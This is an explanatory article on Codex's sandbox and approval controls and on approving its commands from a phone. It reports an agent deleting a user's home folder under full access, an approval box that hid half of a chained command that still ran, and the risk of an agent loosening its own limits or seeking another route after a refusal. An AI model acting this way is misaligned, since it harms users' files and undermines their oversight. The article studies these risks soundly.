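# Approving Codex commands from a phone: how it works and what it means for human oversight

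## Coding agents, sandboxes and approval requests

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is an AI system that completes tasks by reading and editing code and running commands on a computer. It can work for a long time without help, but under its usual settings it stops to ask the user for permission before certain actions. Since May 2026, users have been able to answer from the ChatGPT app on a phone while Codex works on a computer elsewhere.

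A coding agent can fix a bug itself, whereas a chatbot only returns text for the person to act on. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes the process as a loop in which Codex calls a language model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (reading a file, editing one, running a program), and repeats until the task is complete or the user cancels it. A thread consists of the user's messages and everything the model wrote and did in response.

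Suppose a developer maintains a small theatre's booking site, and one of the site's tests has started to fail. A test is a short program that checks whether another program does what it should, and this one checks that people who cancel in time get their money back. The developer types "the refund test fails, find out why and fix it" and goes to make coffee. Codex runs the test and reads the error message. It searches the project for the code that calculates refunds and finds that it compares two dates from different time zones. Codex changes three lines and reruns the test, which now passes. Then it runs all the other tests, and one fails because the project's copy of a date-handling library is too old. Codex proposes to download a newer one.

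Before that last step, Codex has already run several commands without anyone having to approve them. A command with no limits on it can do almost anything the logged-in user can, including deleting family photos and sending saved passwords to a stranger. A refund test requires neither, but models make mistakes, and an agent that reads files and web pages may find instructions that somebody planted there, an attack known as prompt injection.

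### The boundary and the question

Codex has two controls against this, and they are easy to confuse because they usually act together. As OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains, the sandbox sets technical limits on which files and networks the agent's commands can touch, while the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before it crosses those limits. Lecture slides from UT Austin identify the corresponding settings as `sandbox_mode` and `approval_policy`.

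The computer's operating system enforces the sandbox, so the limits hold even if the model has misunderstood the task or somebody has tricked it. The mechanism differs between macOS, Linux and Windows. The limits also cover any program that Codex starts. If Codex ran the theatre's test suite and the tests tried to write into the photo folder, the operating system would block them. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), an engineering post from November, still presents the sandbox as the way Codex runs commands within limits that the user controls.

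Each control has its own settings. The sandbox can be read-only, it can let the agent write in the project folder (OpenAI's name for this is "workspace-write"), or it can be off. Under the approval policy "on-request", Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go further. Under "untrusted", it asks before running any command outside a small trusted set, and under "never" it does not ask at all. Since the user sets the two separately, the combinations can behave in ways that the names don't suggest:

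| Sandbox | Approval policy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On request | Codex reads files and answers questions; it asks before editing, running commands or using the network |
| Read-only | Never | Codex reads files and can do nothing else |
| Project folder writable | On request | Codex edits and runs commands in the project; it asks before going further |
| Project folder writable | Never | Codex does what it can inside the project and cannot ask for more |
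| Off | Never | Codex does anything, and asks about nothing |

"Never ask" is reckless with the sandbox off, but with a read-only sandbox it gives the most tightly confined agent in the table.

The third row is the default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex may write in the active workspace (the project folder and the system's temporary folders), its commands have no network access, and its approval policy is "on request". OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of the desktop app's permissions guide, recommends the same combination for most tasks and labels it "Ask for approval".

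The default is stricter than it sounds. Some folders inside the project stay read-only, including `.git`, where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history, and `.codex`, which can hold Codex's own settings for the project. An agent that could write to `.codex` might be able to loosen its own limits. OpenAI recommends the default only for folders under version control and advises read-only for the others. The page gives no reason, but a likely one is that Git lets the user recover earlier versions of files the agent damages.

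The default settings limit Codex's network access but deliberately allow web search, because the search tool uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

### What triggers an approval request

An approval request is the question Codex puts to the user before an action that its settings do not already allow. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which documents a setting that sends these questions to a second AI agent, has the clearest list of what sets one off:

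- a command that needs more access than the sandbox gives;
- a network connection that the sandbox or the user's settings block;
- an edit to a file outside the folders where Codex may write;
- a call to a connected app or tool, if the tool's labels or the user's settings require approval;
- a visit to a new website, when Codex is operating a browser.

Codex also asks for approval before it starts operating another application on the user's screen. For connected tools, whether it asks largely depends on how the tool is labelled. A tool labelled destructive always triggers a request, whatever its other labels. This rule is sensible, but it relies on the tool's maker to label it honestly.

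Codex can do anything inside the boundary without requesting approval. In the theatre example, that covers reading the code, changing the three lines and running the tests any number of times. The download needs approval because it uses the network. Saving the finished fix to the project's history also needs approval because it writes to the protected `.git` folder, even though many developers would consider this step harmless.

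Whether Codex asks for approval therefore depends on where an action reaches, which is only loosely related to how much harm it can do. Codex has to stop and ask before fetching a public web page, but it could delete the theatre's whole refund module without asking, since permission to write in a folder includes permission to delete files there. It could also, without asking, introduce a subtle error that gives every customer a double refund. The developer would have to find these changes by reading the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, or by having a test that catches them.

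The sandbox greatly reduces the number of approval requests. OpenAI gives this as a main purpose of the sandbox, saying it reduces "approval fatigue", the decline in attention that comes with answering many requests. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user who was approving by hand. They note that the ratio will differ between projects, but even at one action in fourteen, an agent that works all day would interrupt its user often.

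Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, shows what happens when the line runs elsewhere. When Kiro had to fix a failing test, according to Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, it used to pause before running the tests, again before editing the source file, and a third time before rerunning the tests. Codex's default would let all three through. In one week of Kiro's command-line sessions, 15.8% of the agent's tool calls led to a request. (The two companies were counting different things in different settings, so the gap between 15.8% and 7.2% is only a rough guide.)

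### What the user can answer

A request about a command can show the command itself, the folder in which it would run and a reason for it. A request about network access shows the destination instead. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, which describes the messages between Codex and whatever screen the user is looking at, lists five possible answers to a command request: accept, accept for the session, accept and add a standing rule, decline, or cancel. A particular screen does not have to offer all five.

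Accepting once is the narrowest form of approval, but an approved command of this kind still runs outside the sandbox. Installing a package can run code that came with it, and the sandbox no longer confines that code. The developer who approves the library download may think the command only fetches a file.

Accepting for the session extends the yes to identical operations until the user restarts Codex, as a guide on the documentation host Mintlify explains.

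A standing rule lasts longer and covers more. It is a permission given in advance for every command that begins a certain way. OpenAI's *Rules* uses the example of `gh pr view`, a command that displays a proposed code change on the site GitHub. A rule that allows this beginning covers `gh pr view 7888` and every other number too. Codex saves the rule in a file on the computer, and from then on matching commands run outside the sandbox without a question. (Users can also write rules that make Codex ask every time, or that forbid a command outright. Where several rules match, the strictest one wins.)

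Developers often chain commands together, so a rule that allows one command could also let through a dangerous command chained to it. To prevent this, Codex splits simple chains and checks each part separately. The documentation gives the example of `git add . && rm -rf /`, where the first half prepares files for saving and the second half tries to delete everything on the disk. A rule that allows `git add` does not allow the deletion. If a script is too complicated to split safely, Codex checks it as a single block, and the rule for `git add` no longer applies.

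None of this helps if the rule itself is too broad. Allowing all commands that begin with `python` is close to having no sandbox, because they can run programs written in the Python language, which can do nearly anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had that rule. They also found a configuration that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets Codex start a second Codex that has no sandbox and never asks for approval. OpenAI advises users to allow specific commands such as `cargo test`, which runs the tests of a project in the Rust language, and to avoid rules for `python` or `curl`.

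When Codex asks for approval, it may also suggest a rule, which OpenAI tells users to review carefully before accepting. Judging the rule is harder than judging the command, because the rule also covers commands that Codex has not written yet.

The user can refuse a command by either declining or cancelling. If the user declines, the command does not run, but Codex keeps working and may look for another way to achieve the same result. Cancelling also stops Codex from working on the current instruction.

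The list has no answer that means "yes, but do it differently". To redirect the agent, the user refuses and then sends an ordinary message, such as "keep the old library and convert the dates instead", which Codex treats as its next instruction in the thread. This is probably the most useful reply to many requests. It is also the only one the user has to write, which requires some idea of what the agent should have done.

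### Full access

Users who want no interruptions can turn both controls off. OpenAI calls this full access, which is the last row of the table, with no sandbox and an approval policy of "never". The command-line option is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short. OpenAI's documentation marks the mode "not recommended". In the desktop app, full access appears in the permissions menu only after the user enables it in the settings. The app warns that Codex can then edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, and that this "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior".

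Running Codex without its sandbox or approval requests can be reasonable. For example, a developer can run it inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, and rely on the container as the boundary. Even then, OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login. Trębacz and colleagues note that the model is still trained to obey OpenAI's policies when the sandbox is off, but if it fails to, neither the sandbox nor an approval request will stop it.

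If the theatre's developer had chosen full access, Codex would have downloaded the library, saved the fix and perhaps published it without stopping to ask. Under the default settings, it stops at the download and waits for approval. The developer alone then decides whether the command runs outside the sandbox. At a desk, the developer could first open the project, look up the library and see which other parts of the site use it. With a phone, the developer may be on a bus, looking at the command and perhaps a sentence of explanation, and can approve it with one tap. It is unclear how much oversight an approval given that way provides.

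## How a request reaches the phone and what goes back

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI added Codex to the ChatGPT mobile app, which made it possible to approve commands from a phone. OpenAI's launch post, *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), describes a preview for iPhone and Android on every ChatGPT plan, including Free and Go. At first the phone could connect only to a Mac, with Windows support to follow. According to OpenAI, more than 4 million people were using Codex every week by then, but that figure covers all of Codex and doesn't show how many of them wanted to use it on a phone.

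A discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Feature idea*, lists earlier requests from Codex's public code repository, including one for a mobile companion to desktop sessions and one for Codex notifications in the ChatGPT phone app. OpenAI's preview went further than either, letting users move between all their threads, approve commands, switch models and start new work from the phone.

Codex keeps running on the computer, which OpenAI calls the host, and the host still enforces its own sandbox and approval policy. On the phone, the feature is part of the ordinary ChatGPT app. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App* (2026), Codex was still a separate app on the Mac at launch.

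### Pairing the phone with the computer

Setup begins at the computer, so the theatre's developer would have to do it before leaving home. OpenAI's *Remote connections* documentation gave these steps in May. The developer selects "Set up Codex mobile" in the Mac app, which turns on remote access for that Mac and displays a QR code. Scanning the code with the phone opens ChatGPT, where the developer confirms that both devices use the same account and workspace (a shared area that a company or school sets up for its members). If the account requires a second proof of identity, such as a passkey or a company's single sign-on, the developer supplies that too. The Mac then appears in a list on the phone.

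OpenAI tightened pairing in June 2026. The *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) for 25 June announce "authenticated one-to-one QR pairing" between each phone and each host, so a developer with two phones and two Macs now needs four pairings. Connections used since 8 June carried over, and the rest had to be paired again. *Codex Remote from Beta to GA* (Vaughan, 2026), a blogger's guide to the feature, calls the previous arrangement an "open-connection model". OpenAI does not say what that arrangement allowed, and setup had included a QR code since launch. With a separate pairing for each device, a thief who has only the developer's ChatGPT password should not be able to add a phone remotely, because the code appears on the host's screen.

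Signing out turns off remote control but leaves the pairings in place, so anyone getting rid of an old phone would do better to remove it from the list of connected devices in the host's settings.

Pairing did not always work in the first weeks. People who used Sign in with Apple could not set up the feature because the app wrongly showed them a Google sign-in form. A week after launch, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI improves Codex iOS experience with turn completion alerts, new commands, more* that OpenAI had fixed this. Some users also could not reconnect a phone after removing it. In the forum discussion *Codex mobile connection issue*, one of them wrote that the Mac kept prompting for a new scan, which the phone could not complete because it was "already connected". Several people had the same problem, and reinstalling the iPhone app did not help one of them. A later reply said that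 a fix was in place and listed further things to try, starting with setting the clocks on both devices to automatic.

### The journey of one request

With the phone paired, the developer can get on the bus. Back home, Codex has fixed the three lines and wants to download the newer date library. From there, the request makes a round trip:

1. The download needs the network, which the default settings close to commands. Codex holds the command back and creates an approval request.
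2. The Mac sends the request to OpenAI's relay, a service that passes messages between host and phone.
3. The relay delivers it to the ChatGPT app, and the phone alerts the developer that Codex needs attention.
4. The developer opens the thread, reads the request and answers it.
5. The answer travels back through the relay to the Mac.
6. The Mac runs the download or drops it. Codex carries on with the task, and its output starts arriving on the phone.

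A computer on a home or office network normally blocks connections from outside. A user could change the settings to allow them, but exposing a machine that runs commands on request to strangers is risky. OpenAI's relay lets the user's other devices reach the host without exposing it directly to the public internet. It also syncs active threads across the devices where the user is signed in, so a question the developer answers on the phone also appears as answered on the laptop.

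Whether OpenAI could read the messages on their way through is less clear. Its launch post and documentation call the relay "secure" and leave it at that. Vaughan describes the phone's traffic as end-to-end encrypted, meaning that only the phone and the host can unlock the messages and the relay learns little more than which devices are in contact. This may be right, but the evidence for it concerns something else. Vaughan's *Noise Protocol Relay Channels in Codex CLI v0.141* (2026) quotes an OpenAI release note from June about end-to-end encryption for "remote executors", which are machines that run commands for a copy of Codex somewhere else. A phone runs no commands for Codex, so the note does not settle the matter. (It would matter more for a private messenger. Codex's language model normally runs on OpenAI's servers, and in the course of the task it has already received much of what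 the phone displays.)

Many companies keep their code on a remote machine that developers reach through SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer and run commands there. In that case, the phone connects to the Codex app on the developer's own computer, which connects to the remote machine, where the approved command runs. An approval has no effect unless every connection is working.

### What leaves the computer, and what an approval can use

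According to OpenAI, the user's files, credentials, permissions and local setup stay on the host. The phone receives screenshots, terminal output (the text that commands print as they run), diffs, test results and approval requests. It sends back instructions, answers and any photos or files the user attaches.

"Stay" here means only that the phone does not get a copy of the project. The diffs it receives contain lines from the project's files, and the app can also open a whole source file for reading. If one of the theatre's tests printed a password to the terminal, the password would reach the phone with the rest of the output.

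Requests from the phone can also reach files on the computer that have nothing to do with code. In a test for TechFinitive's *How to remote control ChatGPT Codex from your phone*, the tester used the phone to ask Codex to look through the Downloads folder. Codex took this to mean the computer's folder and listed the largest files there. When the tester asked whether anything in it was concerning, Codex found an image of a driving licence and some bank statements.

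An approval from the phone has the same effect as one at the desk. Remote access uses the host's credentials, plugins, browser setup and signed-in websites, and OpenAI's documentation describes no weaker permissions for people who are away from the machine. If the theatre developer's Mac can publish to the live booking site, a command approved from the bus can publish to it too. The host's limits also apply, so a command that the company has forbidden on the Mac remains forbidden when the instruction comes from a phone.

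A paired phone therefore gives access to the computer, and OpenAI warns users to pair only devices they own and trust. The app can ask for Face ID or the phone's passcode before it opens Codex, separately from the phone's own lock. Since 21 May, some users have been able to let Codex keep clicking and typing in Mac apps remotely after the Mac's screen locks.

### What the approval screen shows

Ricouard (2026), who helped build the phone's controls, gives the fullest account of them in *Mastering Codex Remote for engineering*. According to Ricouard, the app presents approval requests for commands, file changes, network access and connected tools, and the user can approve or deny each one. Depending on the request and how the host is set up, an approval may apply once, for the current chat, or "more broadly".

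Those choices resemble the ones Codex offers on a computer, though Ricouard does not say which correspond. "More broadly" probably includes standing rules. If so, one tap on the phone can change what the Mac allows for months afterwards. Ricouard advises picking "the narrowest permission that keeps the work moving". He would approve a familiar command for the whole chat. He would approve an unfamiliar one only once, or deny it and ask Codex for an explanation or a safer approach.

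The user can also choose a thread's general approval behaviour when starting it from the phone. This setting determines how many requests arrive later, so it may matter more than the answer to any one request.

To help decide, the developer can also open the list of changed files, read the diff, open a complete source file when the diff gives too little context, and comment on particular lines. A "side chat" lets them ask about the work without interrupting it. One of Ricouard's sample questions for a side chat is "What should I verify before I approve this command?" The question is sensible, but the answer comes from Codex, which also proposed the command.

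The app has two ways to send another instruction while Codex is working. "Queue" holds the message until Codex has finished its current response, and "Steer" adds it to the work in progress immediately. After refusing the download, the developer could use Steer to tell Codex to convert the dates instead. Ricouard keeps Queue as his default because, in his experience, redirecting the agent by accident is usually worse than waiting.

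Neither Ricouard's guide nor OpenAI's documentation includes a picture of an approval request on a phone, or gives the wording or the order of the buttons. The pictures in the guide show the project list, the message box, a side chat and a diff with a comment on it. Those in the documentation show the setup screens, the project list and the connection settings. It is therefore unclear whether the app always displays the complete command, or whether the folder and the reason for the request appear next to it. Codex can supply all of these at a desk, but the phone app might not display everything it receives.

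Whether the user sees the complete command matters in practice, because the desktop app has shown only part of one. In *Approval only showing start of command*, a forum post, a Mac user describes approval boxes that asked about suspiciously simple commands. To test this, the user had Codex request permission for two commands joined by `&&`. The first activated a Python environment and the second printed a sentence. The approval box showed only the first, but after the user clicked "Approve once", the sentence appeared in the output, so the second command had also run. OpenAI's automated support agent replied that this was a known limitation and advised against approving commands that the user could not see in full.

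The second command in that test was harmless, but any other could have run in its place. When Codex applies standing rules, it checks each part of a chain separately, but that doesn't protect someone who sees only half the chain and approves all of it. The post is about the Mac app and doesn't show that the phone app has the same fault.

### Requests that nobody sees

An approval request is only useful if the user finds out about it. The launch-week edition of OpenAI's *Remote connections* already listed notifications for when Codex finishes a task or needs attention. Users had a different experience. HanakoAbsed, in *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, complained on OpenAI's forum that the approval button could appear small and low on the screen, and that no sufficiently visible notice told the user that Codex was blocked. People might think that it was still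 working, or had stalled, when in fact it was waiting for them. (The post does not make clear whether the small button was on the phone or on another screen.)

HanakoAbsed asked for a push notification that names the action, a lasting "waiting for approval" label in the list of threads and a more prominent button. Forum support promised to pass the suggestion on. Hall reported on 21 May that the iPhone app had gained push notifications for when a task finishes or Codex needs input, which at least partly meets the first request. Ricouard mentions that tapping a completion notice opens its task. Neither Hall nor Ricouard says whether the notifications include the command, and neither describes a way to approve a command from the notification itself.

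OpenAI's documentation covers several other ways for the connection to fail:

| Problem | Likely cause | OpenAI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The host is missing from the phone's list | Codex is closed, remote access is off, or the accounts differ | Open Codex on the host, allow other devices to connect, and match the account and workspace |
| The session disconnects | The host is asleep or offline, or Codex has closed | Keep the host awake and connected |
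| An approval request does not appear | The accounts differ, the pairing has failed, or an administrator has not allowed remote control | Open Codex on the phone, check the account, scan the code again, then ask the administrator |

If requests from a laptop stop reaching the phone, the usual cause is probably that the laptop is asleep. A sleeping computer does not run the agent, so the task makes no progress either. Codex has a setting that keeps a Mac awake while it is plugged in with its lid open. With the lid closed, the Mac also needs an external display. For long tasks, OpenAI suggests a dedicated Mac that stays on.

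These faults mostly cause delays. If the developer's phone loses its signal, the Mac can keep working inside the sandbox until it reaches something that needs approval. *Remote connections* does not describe what happens to a request that is already waiting when the connection drops. It gives no time limit after which Codex would treat an unanswered request as refused, and nothing in it suggests that Codex would ever treat one as approved.

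### What a company can control

In a company's workspace, an administrator may have to enable remote control before anyone can connect a phone. The more detailed controls govern Codex on the host. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes requirements that administrators set and users cannot override. These requirements can, for example, rule out full access and the "never ask" policy, which leaves users with a sandbox and some form of approval. They can also stop Codex from reading certain files, such as those in a user's SSH key folder.

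Administrators can also set rules for particular commands. They can make Codex ask before every `git push`, which sends saved changes to a shared server, or forbid `rm`, which deletes files, but they cannot use these rules to let a command run without approval. The strictest matching rule applies, so a standing rule that an employee accepts on a phone cannot override a stricter company rule.

None of the requirements on that page depends on whether someone is using a phone or a computer, so a company could not use them to let staff approve package downloads from a phone but require a computer for approving changes to the live site. It could set different sandbox limits for different hosts, such as tighter limits for laptops than for shared development machines. But Codex identifies a host by its name, and OpenAI cautions that a name does not prove which machine it is.

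Codex fetches a company's requirements from OpenAI's servers on a "best-effort" basis. If it has no valid saved copy and cannot download a new one, it carries on without the requirements. Administrators can avoid depending on the download by installing the requirements directly on the computers.

### From preview to general release

The feature changed quickly over the summer. The dates here come from OpenAI's release notes:

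| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Preview on iPhone and Android, with Mac hosts only |
| 21 May | Codex can keep operating apps on some Macs after the screen locks |
| 29 May | Windows computers can be hosts |
| 25 June | General release as Codex Remote, with a separate pairing for each phone and host |
| 9 July | The Codex desktop app becomes part of a new ChatGPT desktop app |
| 14 August | ChatGPT desktop app, including Codex, arrives on Linux as a preview |
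| 20 August | Pinned chats stay in sync between the desktop app and iPhones, but not Android phones |

OpenAI's note for 25 June lists the general release as available "on all ChatGPT plans". *Codex Remote GA* (Vaughan, 2026) lists it as covering only "all paid plans". This is almost certainly a mistake, since it contradicts OpenAI's note and the preview had already included the Free and Go plans.

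On the same day, OpenAI released a plugin that lets Codex set up a rented computer at the cloud company DigitalOcean and connect it as a workspace. This could limit the damage from a careless approval. If the rented computer holds only the theatre's code, a bad command approved from the bus can still wreck the project or leak its contents, but the developer's family photos are on another computer.

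It is unclear whether a phone can control the desktop app on Linux. The general release named only Mac and Windows hosts, and the August note announces the app for several versions of Linux without mentioning phone control.

In July, OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Work, an agent for research and office tasks, on the web and on phones. Like Codex, it asks users to approve important actions, and it can run in OpenAI's cloud. For tasks that run on the user's own computer, OpenAI now directs users to Remote, a part of the mobile app where they can see their tasks, approve a requested action and review the results. Setup has moved to a menu on the computer named "Control this Mac or PC".

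GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September, came with extra monitoring for cases in which an agent may have misunderstood its instructions. When the monitoring finds one, it can pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it and decide what to do next. Unlike the sandbox, it checks whether the agent is doing what the user asked, so it might catch an agent that is deleting the theatre's refund module inside the sandbox, where no approval request would appear. OpenAI's note does not explain how such a pause looks to somebody following the work from a phone.

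## The view that a quick answer from a phone keeps a person in charge

The people who built Codex's phone controls believe that a short answer can give a person real control if it comes at the right moment. When OpenAI launched the preview in May, it argued that longer tasks have small moments when the agent needs a person to answer a question, choose a direction or approve the next step, and that a quick check-in then keeps the task moving, prevents rework and gives Codex context it lacks. Ricouard went further, writing "The phone keeps me in control" at the end of his June guide.

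### The argument in steps

Neither of them sets the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Coding agents now work on their own for long stretches, sometimes hours.
2. During that time they sometimes need a decision from a person.
3. The person is often away from the computer when this happens.
4. The phone shows enough for the person to decide well.
5. So people with a phone make more of the decisions themselves.

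Agents can work alone for a long time, but they usually work in short bursts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's own coding agent and a competitor to Codex. It found that the median turn, the period from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. These figures are from last winter, and agents have improved since. In August the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described Codex working for 52 minutes on a video game. Codex also has a `/goal` command, which keeps it working until it judges the goal complete or runs out of its budget. The argument for the phone concerns these long tasks, since people are unlikely to leave their computers during a 45-second one.

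There is also good evidence that agents need people. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns, however, that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

It is harder to say how often the person is away. Many developers clearly wanted to leave their desks, because some built their own phone links before the companies offered any. VentureBeat (2026) describes homemade connections to Claude Code that often timed out. The reviewer in MacStories' *Remodex Is the Best Codex Remote Client for iOS* controlled Codex through an independent developer's app, which saved time otherwise spent viewing the Mac's screen remotely. But the phone also changes how often people are away, since a developer who would once have waited at the desk can now go out.

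The most contested premise is that a phone shows enough to make a decision. Ricouard concedes that it does not replace a large monitor for reading code closely, but he claims that many reviews are waiting on only one or two decisions that don't require one. That is plausible for a choice between two designs, but less obvious for a command whose effects depend on files the user hasn't opened.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. If the theatre's developer leaves the phone at home, Codex stops at the library download and waits until the developer comes back in the evening and decides. A person makes the decision either way, just a few hours sooner with the phone. The phone adds a human decision only if the developer would otherwise have turned off approval requests, for example by choosing full access, or if Codex would have guessed instead of waiting.

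### Direction, information and permission

In one of the four examples in OpenAI's launch post, a user waiting for coffee asks Codex to investigate a bug. Codex reads the relevant files, reproduces the bug in a browser, runs tests and starts fixing it. If Codex needs "clarification or permission", the user supplies it from the phone, and can look at the diff before returning to the computer.

In another example, before leaving for the office, a user starts a refactor, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Halfway through the commute, Codex finds two workable approaches and stops. The user reads the trade-offs on the phone and picks an approach.

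In the other two examples, the user contacts Codex first. Someone coming out of meetings asks it for a briefing before a customer call, and someone out for a walk sends it a new idea. *OpenAI Launches Codex in ChatGPT Mobile for Its 4M Weekly Users* (Ticong, 2026) describes the examples as cases in which the agent needs a decision before it can continue, but that description fits only the coffee and commute examples.

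The examples involve three different things that a user can contribute, and the theatre's booking site shows how they differ:

- **Direction** is a choice about what the agent should do. The developer tells Codex to convert the dates and leave the old library alone.
- **Information** is a fact that the agent lacks. The developer knows that the theatre counts its refund deadline in local time, wherever the customer lives.
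- **Permission** lets the agent do something its settings do not already allow. The developer approves the download.

The case for the phone is strongest when Codex needs direction or information. The developer knows how the theatre treats its customers. If the code doesn't record this, Codex can only guess, but the developer can settle the question with one sentence typed on the bus. If the answer is wrong, the mistake will usually be a few changed lines in the project, which the developer can find and undo before publishing them.

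Permission is different because Codex wrote the command and has read the files it affects, so the developer often has less information about it than Codex has. The developer can contribute only by checking the command before approving it. Once approved, the command runs immediately, outside the sandbox.

OpenAI's examples mostly leave out this harder case. The commute example is only about giving Codex direction. Permission comes up only in the coffee example, as one of two things Codex might need, and OpenAI does not say what the command would be or how the user would judge it.

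Anthropic's study gives some idea of how often each kind of contribution comes up. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read a sample of 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons why the agent had stopped. The right-hand column sorts the most common reasons into the three kinds:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Direction |
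| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Mostly information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Direction or information |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | Information, and sometimes permission |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

By these figures, users face a choice between approaches about three times as often as a request for approval. However, the table seems to cover only stops that the model initiated. Claude Code also has a permission system that by default prompts the user to approve each action, and those prompts probably aren't in the 11%. The table supports OpenAI's claim that agents often need direction, but it cannot show that permission requests are rare.

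A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), suggests why people might find permission requests harder to answer. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. When users answer a permission request, they are therefore deciding something they mostly leave to the agent, rather than a question of direction, which they usually decide themselves.

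The value of a quick answer also depends on who gives it. Anthropic rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, then looked for firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. It found that evidence in 15% of sessions with novices and in 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. The researchers compared similar kinds of work but could not rule out other differences between the users. Still, a developer who knows the theatre's refund rules can probably give Codex a better one-line answer than a newcomer can.

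### What users do with it

First-hand accounts mostly describe people giving agents direction and keeping work going. Willison began using the phone feature this autumn to run agents on several machines. Sometimes an agent needed an API key, a secret code that lets a program use an online service. He did not want to paste keys into the ChatGPT app, so he built a small web page, running on the agent's machine, where he could enter them from his phone.

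*像個 Watch Dogs 用手機控制 ChatGPT Codex 繼續幫你工作?* (otisyellow_tingwei, 2026), a Chinese-language guide from November, explains why a commuting parent would want the feature. The writer's Codex allowance runs out and takes five hours to reset. It often resets when the writer is on a train or out with the children, and the phone lets the writer use it then instead of wasting it. The guide recommends using the phone for decisions, code review and comments rather than as a full terminal. This follows Ricouard's guide, which the writer links to, and the writer was still learning the feature, so the advice isn't independent evidence that the approach works.

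Several people described their habits in *Codex is now in the ChatGPT mobile app*, a Hacker News discussion started by mikeevans. Most of them had been using other tools, since OpenAI's app was a day old. A user called pickleRick243 recommended directing the agent from a phone for up to a couple of hours, without looking at the code, and then reviewing and testing the draft carefully at the computer. Another user, monotype, did not expect to review code on a phone but could imagine using one to stop a task from stalling. A third, woodydesign, named notifications and approving permission requests on the go as the two best features.

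The most sceptical regular user in mikeevans's discussion was jumploops, who had controlled Codex from a phone for a couple of months through a homemade connection. Jumploops still did so every day but got worse results than at a keyboard, because the messages were shorter and more ambiguous, which led to messier code and more rewriting. Jumploops blamed the small screen, the missing keyboard and the habit of using a phone in short bursts, and had started to save larger tasks for the computer. Another user replied that the solution was to write longer messages. This is one person's experience, but it challenges the strongest part of the view by suggesting that people may give poorer direction from a phone.

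The benefits these users report are mainly convenience and saved time. None of them describes stopping a dangerous command from a phone, though it may still happen.

### Anthropic and GitHub made the same bet

Anthropic announced a similar feature, Remote Control for Claude Code, on 24 February 2026, almost three months before OpenAI's preview. Product manager Noah Zweben told users they could walk the dog "without losing your flow" (ASCII.jp, 2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Remote Control feature brings Claude Code to mobile devices* describes a research preview for Max plan subscribers. Anthropic later extended the feature to all plans.

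Remote Control works much like OpenAI's version. According to Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control*, the agent keeps running on the user's machine, and the phone connects to that session. Claude decides when to send a notification, typically when a long task finishes or when it needs a decision from the user. When a user starts Remote Control as a standalone server, the sandbox is off by default, so protection depends more on the user's approvals than it does under Codex's default settings.

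GitHub has added remote control to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. Users can answer the agent's questions and permission requests from GitHub's website or mobile app while the terminal stays active, and the agent acts on whichever response arrives first.

Three companies offer much the same feature, which is good evidence that developers want it. It is weaker evidence that developers approve commands carefully, because a company can sell a convenient product without knowing how closely its users read what they approve.

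### Does a fast answer count as oversight?

One objection is that this view counts speed as oversight. OpenAI's launch post emphasizes keeping work moving, and Ricouard's rule is to pick the narrowest permission that unblocks the work. A developer who approves every request within five seconds, without reading any of them, would do well by that standard because the agent could keep making progress. Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026) raised a related concern on launch day, that people could make more mistakes when they approve an agent's actions while multitasking on a small screen.

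Defenders can reply that a slow answer isn't necessarily careful. A request that waits four hours for the developer to get home may still get a two-second glance. Phone users can also refuse a request they don't understand, as Ricouard advises, or leave it until they are back at the computer.

A quick reply can also improve control when the agent is going wrong. One of Ricouard's sample messages tells Codex to stop investigating the user interface and check the server instead. Sending that message after ten minutes could prevent most of an afternoon's work in the wrong place, whereas once Codex has finished, the person can only ask it to start again.

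The best reply from people who hold this view may be that long waits tempt users to let Codex run without stopping for approval, which can lead to lost files. In July, Willison quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that Codex had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access and were not using Auto-review, the setting that sends approval requests to a second AI agent. The model had tried to point the computer's name for the user's home folder to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. If being able to answer from a phone leads people to keep a sandbox they would otherwise turn off, it makes them safer even when they approve commands hastily, though most of that safety would come from the sandbox.

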